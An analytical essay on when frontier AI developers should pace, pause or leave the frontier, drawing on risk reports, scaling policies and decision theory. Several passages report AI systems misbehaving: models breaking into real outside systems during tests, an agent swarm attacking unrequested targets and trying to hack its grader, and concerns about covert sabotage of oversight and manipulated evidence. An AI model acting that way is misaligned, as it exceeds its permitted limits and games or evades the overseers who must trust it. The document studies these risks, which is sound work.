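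Developers can also monitor models after release, usually by having another AI system review their actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One such property is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

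### What risk reports claim

Anthropic combines test results with other evidence in risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first trial of the format, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. They described the existing risk and did not argue that it met a level set in advance. A stopping rule needs such a level, so someone else has to supply it.

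Their conclusion rested partly on moderate confidence that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and partly on its limited ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. That limited ability is reassuring about Opus 4, but a model too weak to do serious harm is safe even in the hard world, so its good record doesn't help us tell which world we are in and cannot lower the 10 to 60 percent range.

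The ratings have since risen. In a 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and acknowledged that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary also reports that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between models.

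"Low" and "very low" are not probabilities, so a developer can't enter them into Bayes' theorem. The August report's argument also depends on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If they did, seeing no sabotage would be weak evidence that none had happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

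Outside reviewers have had uneven access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR, the organisation they work for, later saw extensive private data on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence and could not be sure they agreed on whether the threshold had been crossed. A rule that halts training at such a threshold will produce the same argument, with far more money at stake.

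### The time between a warning and a stop

Even a good test can't help decide when to stop if its result comes too late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering material for METR. A search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

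These incidents were far from catastrophic, but the seven-month delay is worrying. At the average hazard of 7.7 percent a month implied by the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe over seven months would be 42 percent. Outside reviews also take time. METR published its review of automated research nearly four months after its July 15 cutoff for which models to cover, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Evaluators who work inside a company could shorten such delays.

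Corrections can also arrive after the decisions they should have informed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered contractors had been chatting with its models without those filters. It then changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thinks the missing filters are very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but concedes that the discovery makes it more likely that similar unknown problems exist.

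A developer should set its stopping point well before the level of danger it wants to avoid. The margin has to cover the progress the developer expects to make while it detects and confirms a problem and winds down training. In a fast takeoff, this could mean stopping while the models still look safe, which makes the decision harder to defend.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied levels of capability to required safeguards. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company would pause, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures.

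Anthropic loosened its tests before it dropped the promise. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger threshold, saying that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It began requiring a full assessment after six months of improvements to an existing model, instead of three. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards when a model reached an early level of autonomy, having concluded that this level did not need them.

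The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful firms set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation.

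Anthropic still makes two commitments to delay. The first, which resembles burning a lead, applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second, which resembles conditional pacing, applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither commitment covers the case many people worry about most, where a less careful rival is close behind.

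Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some observers now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless, and asks on their behalf why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The criticism has merit, because the competition Anthropic cited was foreseeable in 2023. But the running example partly supports the new policy. At *s* = 10, a developer that stops alone after a weak failure does more harm than good by its own estimate, though that estimate is hardly impartial.

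Other developers had already made their promises conditional. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred further development of models whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind envisaged pausing development if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

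### Why the promise is hard to keep

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a general account of plans that are best when made but not when the time comes to carry them out. They called this *time inconsistency*. One of their examples is a government that announces it will not build flood defences, to discourage people from settling on a flood plain. If people build houses there anyway, the government will want to protect them. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

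A promise to stop has the same weakness. Suppose *s* is 10 and the developer promises to leave after a failure on the weak test. With a 35 percent chance of the hard world, a failure is about 7 percent likely, and leaving would then lose 5.5 points compared with pacing, so the expected loss from the promise is about 0.4 points. The promise is worth making if it persuades rivals to take more care beforehand and that care is worth a full point. But once a model has failed, the rivals have already taken that care, and keeping the promise would only lose the developer 5.5 points. The developer will want to break the promise, and rivals who expect this won't take the extra care.

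The developer's commercial interests make its promise to stop less credible, even when stopping is still better for the world. After a failure on the strong test, leaving beats pacing by only 0.2 points at *s* = 10. A board that gives even a little weight to its shareholders' losses will find reasons to doubt the test. At *s* = 25 the advantage is 13.4 points, which is much harder to dismiss. So steps that make stopping more effective, such as agreements with rivals, also make a promise to stop more credible.

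One remedy is to make the promise difficult to change. Semafor quoted an Anthropic board member describing the abandoned rule as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", after Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Unlike Ulysses, Anthropic could release itself. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that oversees the company.

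A rule that nobody can change would also make any mistake in it permanent. Anthropic's 2024 revision suggests that one of its original triggers was set too low, and a company bound to it would have tightened its safeguards unnecessarily. It seems better to bind the developer to an outside decision than to a fixed threshold. An independent body with no stake in the result could revise the threshold as the science improves, and a government could apply the same rule to rivals, perhaps through limits on the pace of development that change with the evidence.

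### Who should have to prove what

When tests are weak, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof. At *s* = 25, pacing and leaving are equal when the chance of the hard world is 44 percent. If the range for that chance is 9.5 to 58.7 percent, a developer can't show that it is below 44 percent and a critic can't show that it is above, so whichever of them has the burden of proof loses.

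There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the models and the data, profits from continuing, and decides which outsiders see what. If critics bore the burden, a developer could win by withholding access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Paul Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry put the burden on developers, who should make a "strong argument" for safety and ideally have third parties judge it. Anthropic also recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. It does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

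The standard of proof matters as much as the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator requires the top of the range to fall from 60 percent to below 5 percent. With the strong test, three independent passes would be enough, and a model would achieve them 86 percent of the time if alignment were easy or of middling difficulty. With the weak test, a model would need 62 passes in a row. Only 4 percent of models would manage that even if alignment were easy, so the requirement would amount to a ban. The 62 tests would also have to be independent, which they would not be if the model passed each one because it detected that it was being tested.

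A regulator that doesn't want a ban would do better to require stronger tests before it allows more capable models than to lower the standard and accept more risk because the tests are bad. Requiring stronger tests gives developers a reason to invest in evaluation, since better evidence becomes the quickest way to get approval. If alignment is too hard to solve in time, good tests will tend to delay or prevent approval, as they should.

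Someone also has to understand the argument that a system is safe enough to use. In other dangerous industries, companies present this argument as a *safety case*, which is structured and backed by evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent safety case that no human really understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain and challenge the argument, predict what follows from it, and say what they do not understand. They worked through two scenarios with their method but have not yet used its tests to assess real decision-makers.

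Barrett and colleagues suggest that failing to understand a highly advanced AI system may itself be useful information. That failure is a reason to withhold approval if the developer bears the burden of proof, but if critics bear it, the developer can admit that nobody understands the system and release it anyway.

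## Whether a developer should stay at the frontier

Several frontier developers think AI may be extremely dangerous and build it anyway. The strongest argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some of the most important safety research needs frontier models.
2. A careful developer at the frontier changes how other developers behave.
3. If that developer left, its rivals would hardly slow down.
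4. If the danger turns out to be too great, the developer will notice in time and stop.

In the running example, the first two premises support pacing's 20-point lead over leaving in the middling world. The third keeps *s* low, and the fourth raises pacing's payoff in the hard world.

To see how much depends on each premise, suppose that leaving's middling payoff would rise from 45 to 55 if safety research didn't need frontier models. Suppose also that pacing's middling payoff would fall from 65 to 55 if the developer had no influence on its rivals, and that pacing's payoff in the hard world would rise from 8 to 20 if the developer could reliably promise to stop, as in an earlier variation.

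| Premises that hold (apart from the third) | Leaving beats pacing on expected value if *s* exceeds | Under maxmin expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 45.1 | 29.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 33.1 | 17.0 |
| Only 1 or only 2 | 23.8 | 13.7 |
| None | 14.5 | 10.3 |

The race models suggested an *s* of 14 to 16 if three developers contribute equally to the danger and the other two stay in the race. At those values, a developer that follows maxmin expected utility should leave if either of the first two premises fails and it has no reliable way to stop. A developer that maximizes expected value is near the threshold for leaving only if all three premises fail.

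### Research on the newest models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive gives the best recent case for the first premise (Amodei 2026). He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

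This is a good reason to have today's models but a much weaker reason to train the next ones, since a developer that stopped now would still have the current ones. Amodei partly accepts this, because he wants to spend an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The remaining argument for training the next models is Anthropic's older one, that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.

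When Anthropic made that argument in 2023, one reason it gave for building large models was that new abilities emerge in them unpredictably. Critics answered that dangerous abilities could emerge just as unpredictably, so a developer that expects surprises should first explain those that have already happened, such as the jump in ability between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4.

They also objected that work suited to optimistic worlds can do harm in pessimistic ones. Anthropic said at the time that its research leaned towards optimistic scenarios, where it could most easily improve the odds of success, perhaps from 20 to 30 percent. But that research came with rapid scaling, which is fairly harmless if alignment is easy and very dangerous if it is nearly impossible. A company that takes every scenario seriously can also defend scaling against any criticism by pointing to a scenario where the criticism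 doesn't apply.

The objection is right that no single policy suits every world. How much this counts against staying depends on what the developer could achieve by leaving in the hard world. At *s* = 10, pacing is only two points worse than leaving in that world, because the outcome is bad either way. But if leading the field makes a general halt less likely, staying does much more harm. With a payoff of 80 if everyone stops and 5 if nobody does, each percentage-point drop in the chance of a halt lowers the expected payoff by 0.75 points.

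### Influence on other developers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his version of the second premise the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. When a candidate accepts a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible.

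Amodei says the leading company can pull others upward with more force, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) uses both concessions against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that if Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, others will copy the racing as well as the example. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks the example falls far short of what safety requires, and a worse one if Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

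Events in the autumn of 2026 appear to support the premise. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman also backed pacing and accepted that it would have a downside.

But the timing suggests a common cause. Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, September 12. Bloomberg had reported by Friday that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model that week to strengthen its safeguards. Both companies were reacting to the same alarming incidents, and OpenAI might have done much the same if Anthropic had not existed.

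OpenAI's later proposal also differs from Anthropic's. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. If that is right, the running example's payoffs of 85 to 95 in the easy world are too high, because solving alignment would not be enough to keep people in control.

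So far the agreement is mostly in words. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) observes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say AI is moving too fast but keep building it. The White House science adviser told them they were free to stop.

Other critics deny that Anthropic is a careful leader. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it on November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI, which Anthropic itself warns could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center separately accuses Anthropic of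 warning the public about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

The first charge seems the hardest to answer, because an investor who pays for faster self-improvement will expect to get it. But the statement is weak evidence about whether Anthropic should leave the frontier. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The two agree that Anthropic's image is misleading, but they are very unlikely to agree on what would happen if it left.

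### What rivals would do without it

The main evidence for the third premise is how close the competitors are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Rivals would therefore soon reach any capability a departing company was about to build.

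In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley uses illustrative numbers to turn this into a case for staying. If there is about an 80 percent chance that things go right when Anthropic builds superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet for Anthropic.

The arithmetic works only if staying guarantees that Anthropic wins the race. If it has a one-in-three chance of winning, its presence raises the chance of a good outcome by a third of 20 percentage points, or about 6.7. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by more than 6.7 points whichever developer wins, the world is better off without it. Amodei concedes that leading accelerates the field, so anyone defending this argument has to estimate by how much.

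The second and third premises are also in some tension. If rivals pay close attention to what Anthropic does, they might also respond to its departure. Giving up a business that investors had just valued at $1.5 trillion would be a more convincing warning than any essay. The premises are compatible if Anthropic's influence comes from competing for staff and customers, since it would lose that influence by leaving. But a defender of staying still has to explain why rivals would copy a careful competitor yet ignore its decision to give up such a valuable business.

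Amodei's view of what rivals would accept has changed quickly. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democratic countries slowed down. By September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models' capabilities.

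Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

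Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but neither addresses Amodei's January argument that authoritarian countries would ignore it. His September plan treats that problem separately. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, and attempts at agreements with authoritarian governments would follow, while the United States maintains its export controls on China. The second essay still rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely.

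Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Lifland and Amodei make different guesses about how a foreign government would respond, and neither has much evidence. Amodei's change of mind within eight months is a reason to be wary of anyone's confident estimate of *s*.

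### Whether it would stop

Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2023 statement, because the company now continues until someone persuades it that safe AI is impossible. The baseline calculation gives this standard some support at *s* = 10, where leaving is better only if the hard world is at least about 87 percent likely. At *s* = 25, leaving is better from about 44 percent, so a developer that waited to be convinced would stay too long.

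Anthropic has dropped its earlier promise to pause and now relies partly on outsiders to notice danger. In September it committed to *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with roughly an employee's access. Their job is to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's reason for wanting them, which is that Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

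METR has since assessed Anthropic and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. An outside group can therefore publish findings that are awkward for a company that is supposed to be slowing down. But if evaluators only verify and report, the company still decides whether to stop.

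Anthropic has also shown that it will accept some delay. It postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

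The delay is evidence that a frontier developer can hold back during a race, but it does not test the fourth premise, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle this by reporting what the company had planned to do with its computers.

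### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. He recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, originally compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day waits, he changed the 50 to 85. If superintelligence is six model generations away, as he supposes, six such waits total 12 weeks.

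Lifland modelled how much each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period, throughout the takeoff | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
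|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay also postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock explain that waiting achieves so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The two analyses support each other less than they appear to, because both use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

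Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. A 60-day waiting period adds about a third of a year. Each day of waiting adds roughly two days of delay, and somewhat less as the waiting period gets longer, so a full year of delay would take a waiting period of at least six months.

Counting days leaves out some benefits. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal a model, and Lifland values the 14-day wait as practice. A company also has good reason not to adopt the longer, 126-day wait alone. That is longer than the few months that usually separate American developers, so the company could easily lose its lead before the wait ended.

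Still, the running example assumed a form of pacing that improved the payoff in the middling world by ten points over full speed. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and the example's payoffs depend on the answer. Suppose that the example's pacing means a one-year delay and that its effects are proportional to the length of the delay. A 37-day delay, which we can call token pacing, then gives payoffs of about 94.7, 56 and 5.3, barely different from those for full speed.

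### Comparing the thresholds

This table compares the main decision rules. The third column converts each threshold for *s* into the chance that the developer's departure would make everyone else stop, again using payoffs of 80 if they do and 5 if they don't. The last column compares leaving with staying at full speed, for a developer that does not really intend to pace.

| Rule | Leaving beats pacing if *s* exceeds | Implied chance that everyone stops | Leaving beats full speed if *s* exceeds |
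|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 8 | 4% | 5 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 17 | 16% | 11.7 |
| Minimax regret | 28 | 31% | 15 |
| Expected value, 35% chance of the hard world | 33 | 37% | 23.6 |

Maximality permits only pacing when *s* is below 17, and both pacing and leaving when *s* is above 17. Maxmin expected utility has the same threshold because both rules depend on whether leaving is better than pacing when the hard world is 60 percent likely.

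The thresholds rise as the rules give more weight to the middling world, where leaving scores 20 points less than pacing. Maximin gives that loss no weight, while minimax regret counts it in full because it is leaving's largest regret. A developer doesn't need to settle every philosophical dispute about these rules before it chooses, because they all favour pacing if *s* is below 8, and the four in the table all favour leaving if *s* is above 33. Between those values, the decision depends on which rule the developer uses.

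At an *s* of 14 to 16, a developer that really paces should leave only under maximin. If staying means going at full speed, the developer should also leave under maxmin expected utility, and minimax regret is about evenly balanced between staying and leaving. Token pacing hardly helps, because the threshold under maxmin expected utility is then about 12. So a cautious developer can justify staying at these values of *s* only if it slows down enough to make a difference.

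Pacing can also fail because the developer loses too much influence. If less careful rivals overtake it, they set the standards and decide how to use the most capable systems. Under maxmin expected utility, full speed beats pacing if this loss lowers pacing's payoff in the middling world from 65 to below 49. When the hard world has a 60 percent chance and the easy and middling worlds have 20 percent each, the expected payoff is 33 for full speed and 23.2 plus a fifth of the middling-world payoff for pacing.

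To judge how likely that is, suppose that a developer whose rivals overtake it does no better in the middling world than one that left, and so gets 45 instead of 65. At *s* = 10, the rules then give these limits:

| Rule | Full speed beats pacing if pacing's middling payoff is below | Implied chance that rivals overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 54.8 | 51% |
| Minimax regret | 50 | 75% |
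| Maxmin expected utility | 49 | 80% |
| Maximin | No realistic value | – |

A developer that thinks it will probably lose the lead by pacing can therefore defend racing on expected value, but a more cautious developer needs to be nearly certain of this to justify racing. Even then, leaving the frontier may be better. Under maxmin expected utility, once pacing's middling payoff is below 49, leaving beats both racing and pacing if *s* is above 11.7. A company that says it can't slow down therefore also has to argue against leaving.

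### Who estimates *s*

Whether a developer may keep its business depends on its own estimate of *s*. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, and sums like that probably affect how its managers judge the consequences of leaving the frontier. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describing the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Many people inside a company can sincerely overrate its importance, because those who doubt it tend to leave.

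The size of the likely error affects the choice of decision rule. If a developer reports *s* = 10, the true value would have to be 3.3 times as high to change its decision under expected value, but only 1.7 times as high under maxmin expected utility. Since the estimate is little more than a guess about politics, it could easily be too low by a factor of 1.7.

Competition makes the problem worse even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose five developers ought to leave, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should stay. The chance that at least one stays is then 83 percent. The companies remaining at the frontier would be those that had made the most optimistic mistakes, and they would cite one another's presence as the reason leaving was useless.

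A useful check is to ask a developer what would happen if its closest rival left the frontier. A developer that expects its rival's departure to make the world much safer, but expects its own to change nothing, needs to explain the difference. It may have a good explanation, such as better safeguards, but the rival probably believes the same about itself, and they can't both be right.

It would also help if an independent panel estimated *s*. The company could tell the panel about its lead, its plans and the safety research it shares, and the panel could publish a range for *s* with reasons. The panel would still be guessing about rivals and governments, but it would have no financial stake in the company. If the company disagreed, it could publicly explain why.

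### Working just behind the frontier

Besides pacing and leaving, a developer could avoid racing by letting a rival go first and training only models slightly less capable than the best ones already in use elsewhere. It would keep its staff, some of its revenue and models good enough for most safety research. Carlsmith separates three things that help people develop AI safely: progress on safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. A company just behind the frontier could still contribute to safety methods and risk evaluation while restraining its own development.

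Some of the evidence for staying at the frontier also supports staying a few months behind it. The models Amodei calls a gold mine already exist, and he accepts that a company can influence others without leading. Gould and Bostock found that waiting barely slows capability research because slightly older models are nearly as useful. If the same is true of safety research, a developer a few months behind would learn almost as much as one at the frontier.

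Suppose that following closely scores 90 in the easy world and 60 in the middling one, which is two and five points below pacing. It then beats pacing at *s* = 10 if its payoff in the hard world, where pacing scores 8, is high enough:

| Rule | Following beats pacing if its payoff in the hard world exceeds |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 8 |
| Maxmin expected utility | 10.3 |
| Minimax regret | 13 |
| Expected value | 14.5 |

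If three developers contribute equally to the danger, one leaving the frontier completely raises the payoff in the hard world to 14. Following closely would remove only part of one developer's contribution, so its payoff would be lower. This could be enough for maxmin expected utility, but not for expected value.

Following behind the frontier has two weaknesses. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, a follower reduces the danger only by putting less pressure on the leader. And if the most careful developers all choose to follow, the least careful one will lead. Following makes most sense for a developer whose rivals are about as careful as it is, but that developer also has the least reason to think its own place at the frontier matters.

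## What a government should require

Unlike a single company, a government can make domestic rivals slow down too, send inspectors to check that they do, and offer other governments a deal on the same terms. The payoff *s* when a single developer leaves then matters much less. The main questions become how strict a common limit should be and how likely it is to hold.

Many people at frontier AI companies have asked for this. The AI Futures Project describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,000 of these companies' employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company or interest group, should decide how fast AI advances. That argument is convenient for a company that would rather not slow down first, but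 the race models still support it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask in *Technology Speed Limits* what rule a regulator should set for a firm that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. The technology in their model is either beneficial or dangerous, and nobody knows which at the start. People can find out in two ways. *Learning by doing* means scaling the technology up and watching what happens, which is risky because nobody can scale it down again. *Learning by waiting* means holding it at its present scale over time, which delays the benefits. Some dangers can be discovered only by doing both, such as a side effect that appears only at a large scale and after several years.

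Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps the scale of the technology at each date and raises the cap only as far as the evidence so far justifies. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. Firms may scale up more slowly than the cap allows.

An invented example shows why the rule works. Suppose that moving to the next level would gain society 10 points if the technology is beneficial and lose it 30 if it is dangerous. The regulator thinks danger is 20 percent likely, so the expected gain is 2 points and the cap allows the move. The firm bears only half of any harm, so it will go ahead unless it thinks danger is more than 40 percent likely. If it has no private information, it moves up to the cap, as the regulator would have done. If it has privately learned that danger is 50 percent likely,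 it stays where it is, and society avoids an expected loss of 10 points. Because the firm ignores half the harm, society has an even stronger reason to hold back whenever the firm prefers to.

On average, then, society does at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology, whatever the firm knows and however much harm it ignores. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator's own choice is the best available.

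The limit is also time-consistent, unlike the developer's promise to stop in the earlier example. A regulator that reconsiders the limit later has no reason to replace it, whatever it has learned by then. Other schemes can match the guarantee at the outset. For instance, a regulator could tax a firm that stays well below the limit and refund the tax as the firm approaches it. But partway through, the regulator would do better to drop the refund, because some firms would then stop earlier. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the plain speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. The proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. A government that changes hands or gives in to lobbying could still loosen the limit for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

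The guarantee covers uncertainty about what firms know and want, but not about the danger itself, because the regulator calculates the cap from a single prior probability. In the example, the cap allows the next level if that probability is below 25 percent and forbids it above that. A regulator whose credal set runs from 10 to 60 percent would expect a gain of 6 points at 10 percent and a loss of 14 at 60 percent. It could follow maxmin expected utility and forbid the next level, but the theorems don't cover that case.

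The model can also include safety research. If a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but more slowly at larger scales, an adaptive limit is still the best rule. In the pessimistic scenario, the technology hardly ever becomes safe, so waiting is useful only for the information it provides.

### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that makes two promises. A *risk ceiling* limits the monthly hazard. A *development deadline* limits how late any level of capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake. The hazard at any moment is

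*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end, and *F*′ is how fast it rises. The term *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world for a month, and *k* is the danger of each further step up. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to it halves the hazard. Slowing down gives researchers more time to build *S* but adds months of exposure to *h*.

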